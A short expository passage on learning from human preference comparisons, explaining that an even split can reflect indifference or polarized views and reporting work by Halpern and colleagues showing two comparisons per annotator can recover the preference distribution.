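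Even for questions of taste, an even split between two responses can mean either that everyone is indifferent or that each half of the population strongly prefers a different response. A single answer disappoints no one in the first case but half the users in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preferences. Developers could then mix answers only for the prompts on which people strongly disagree.
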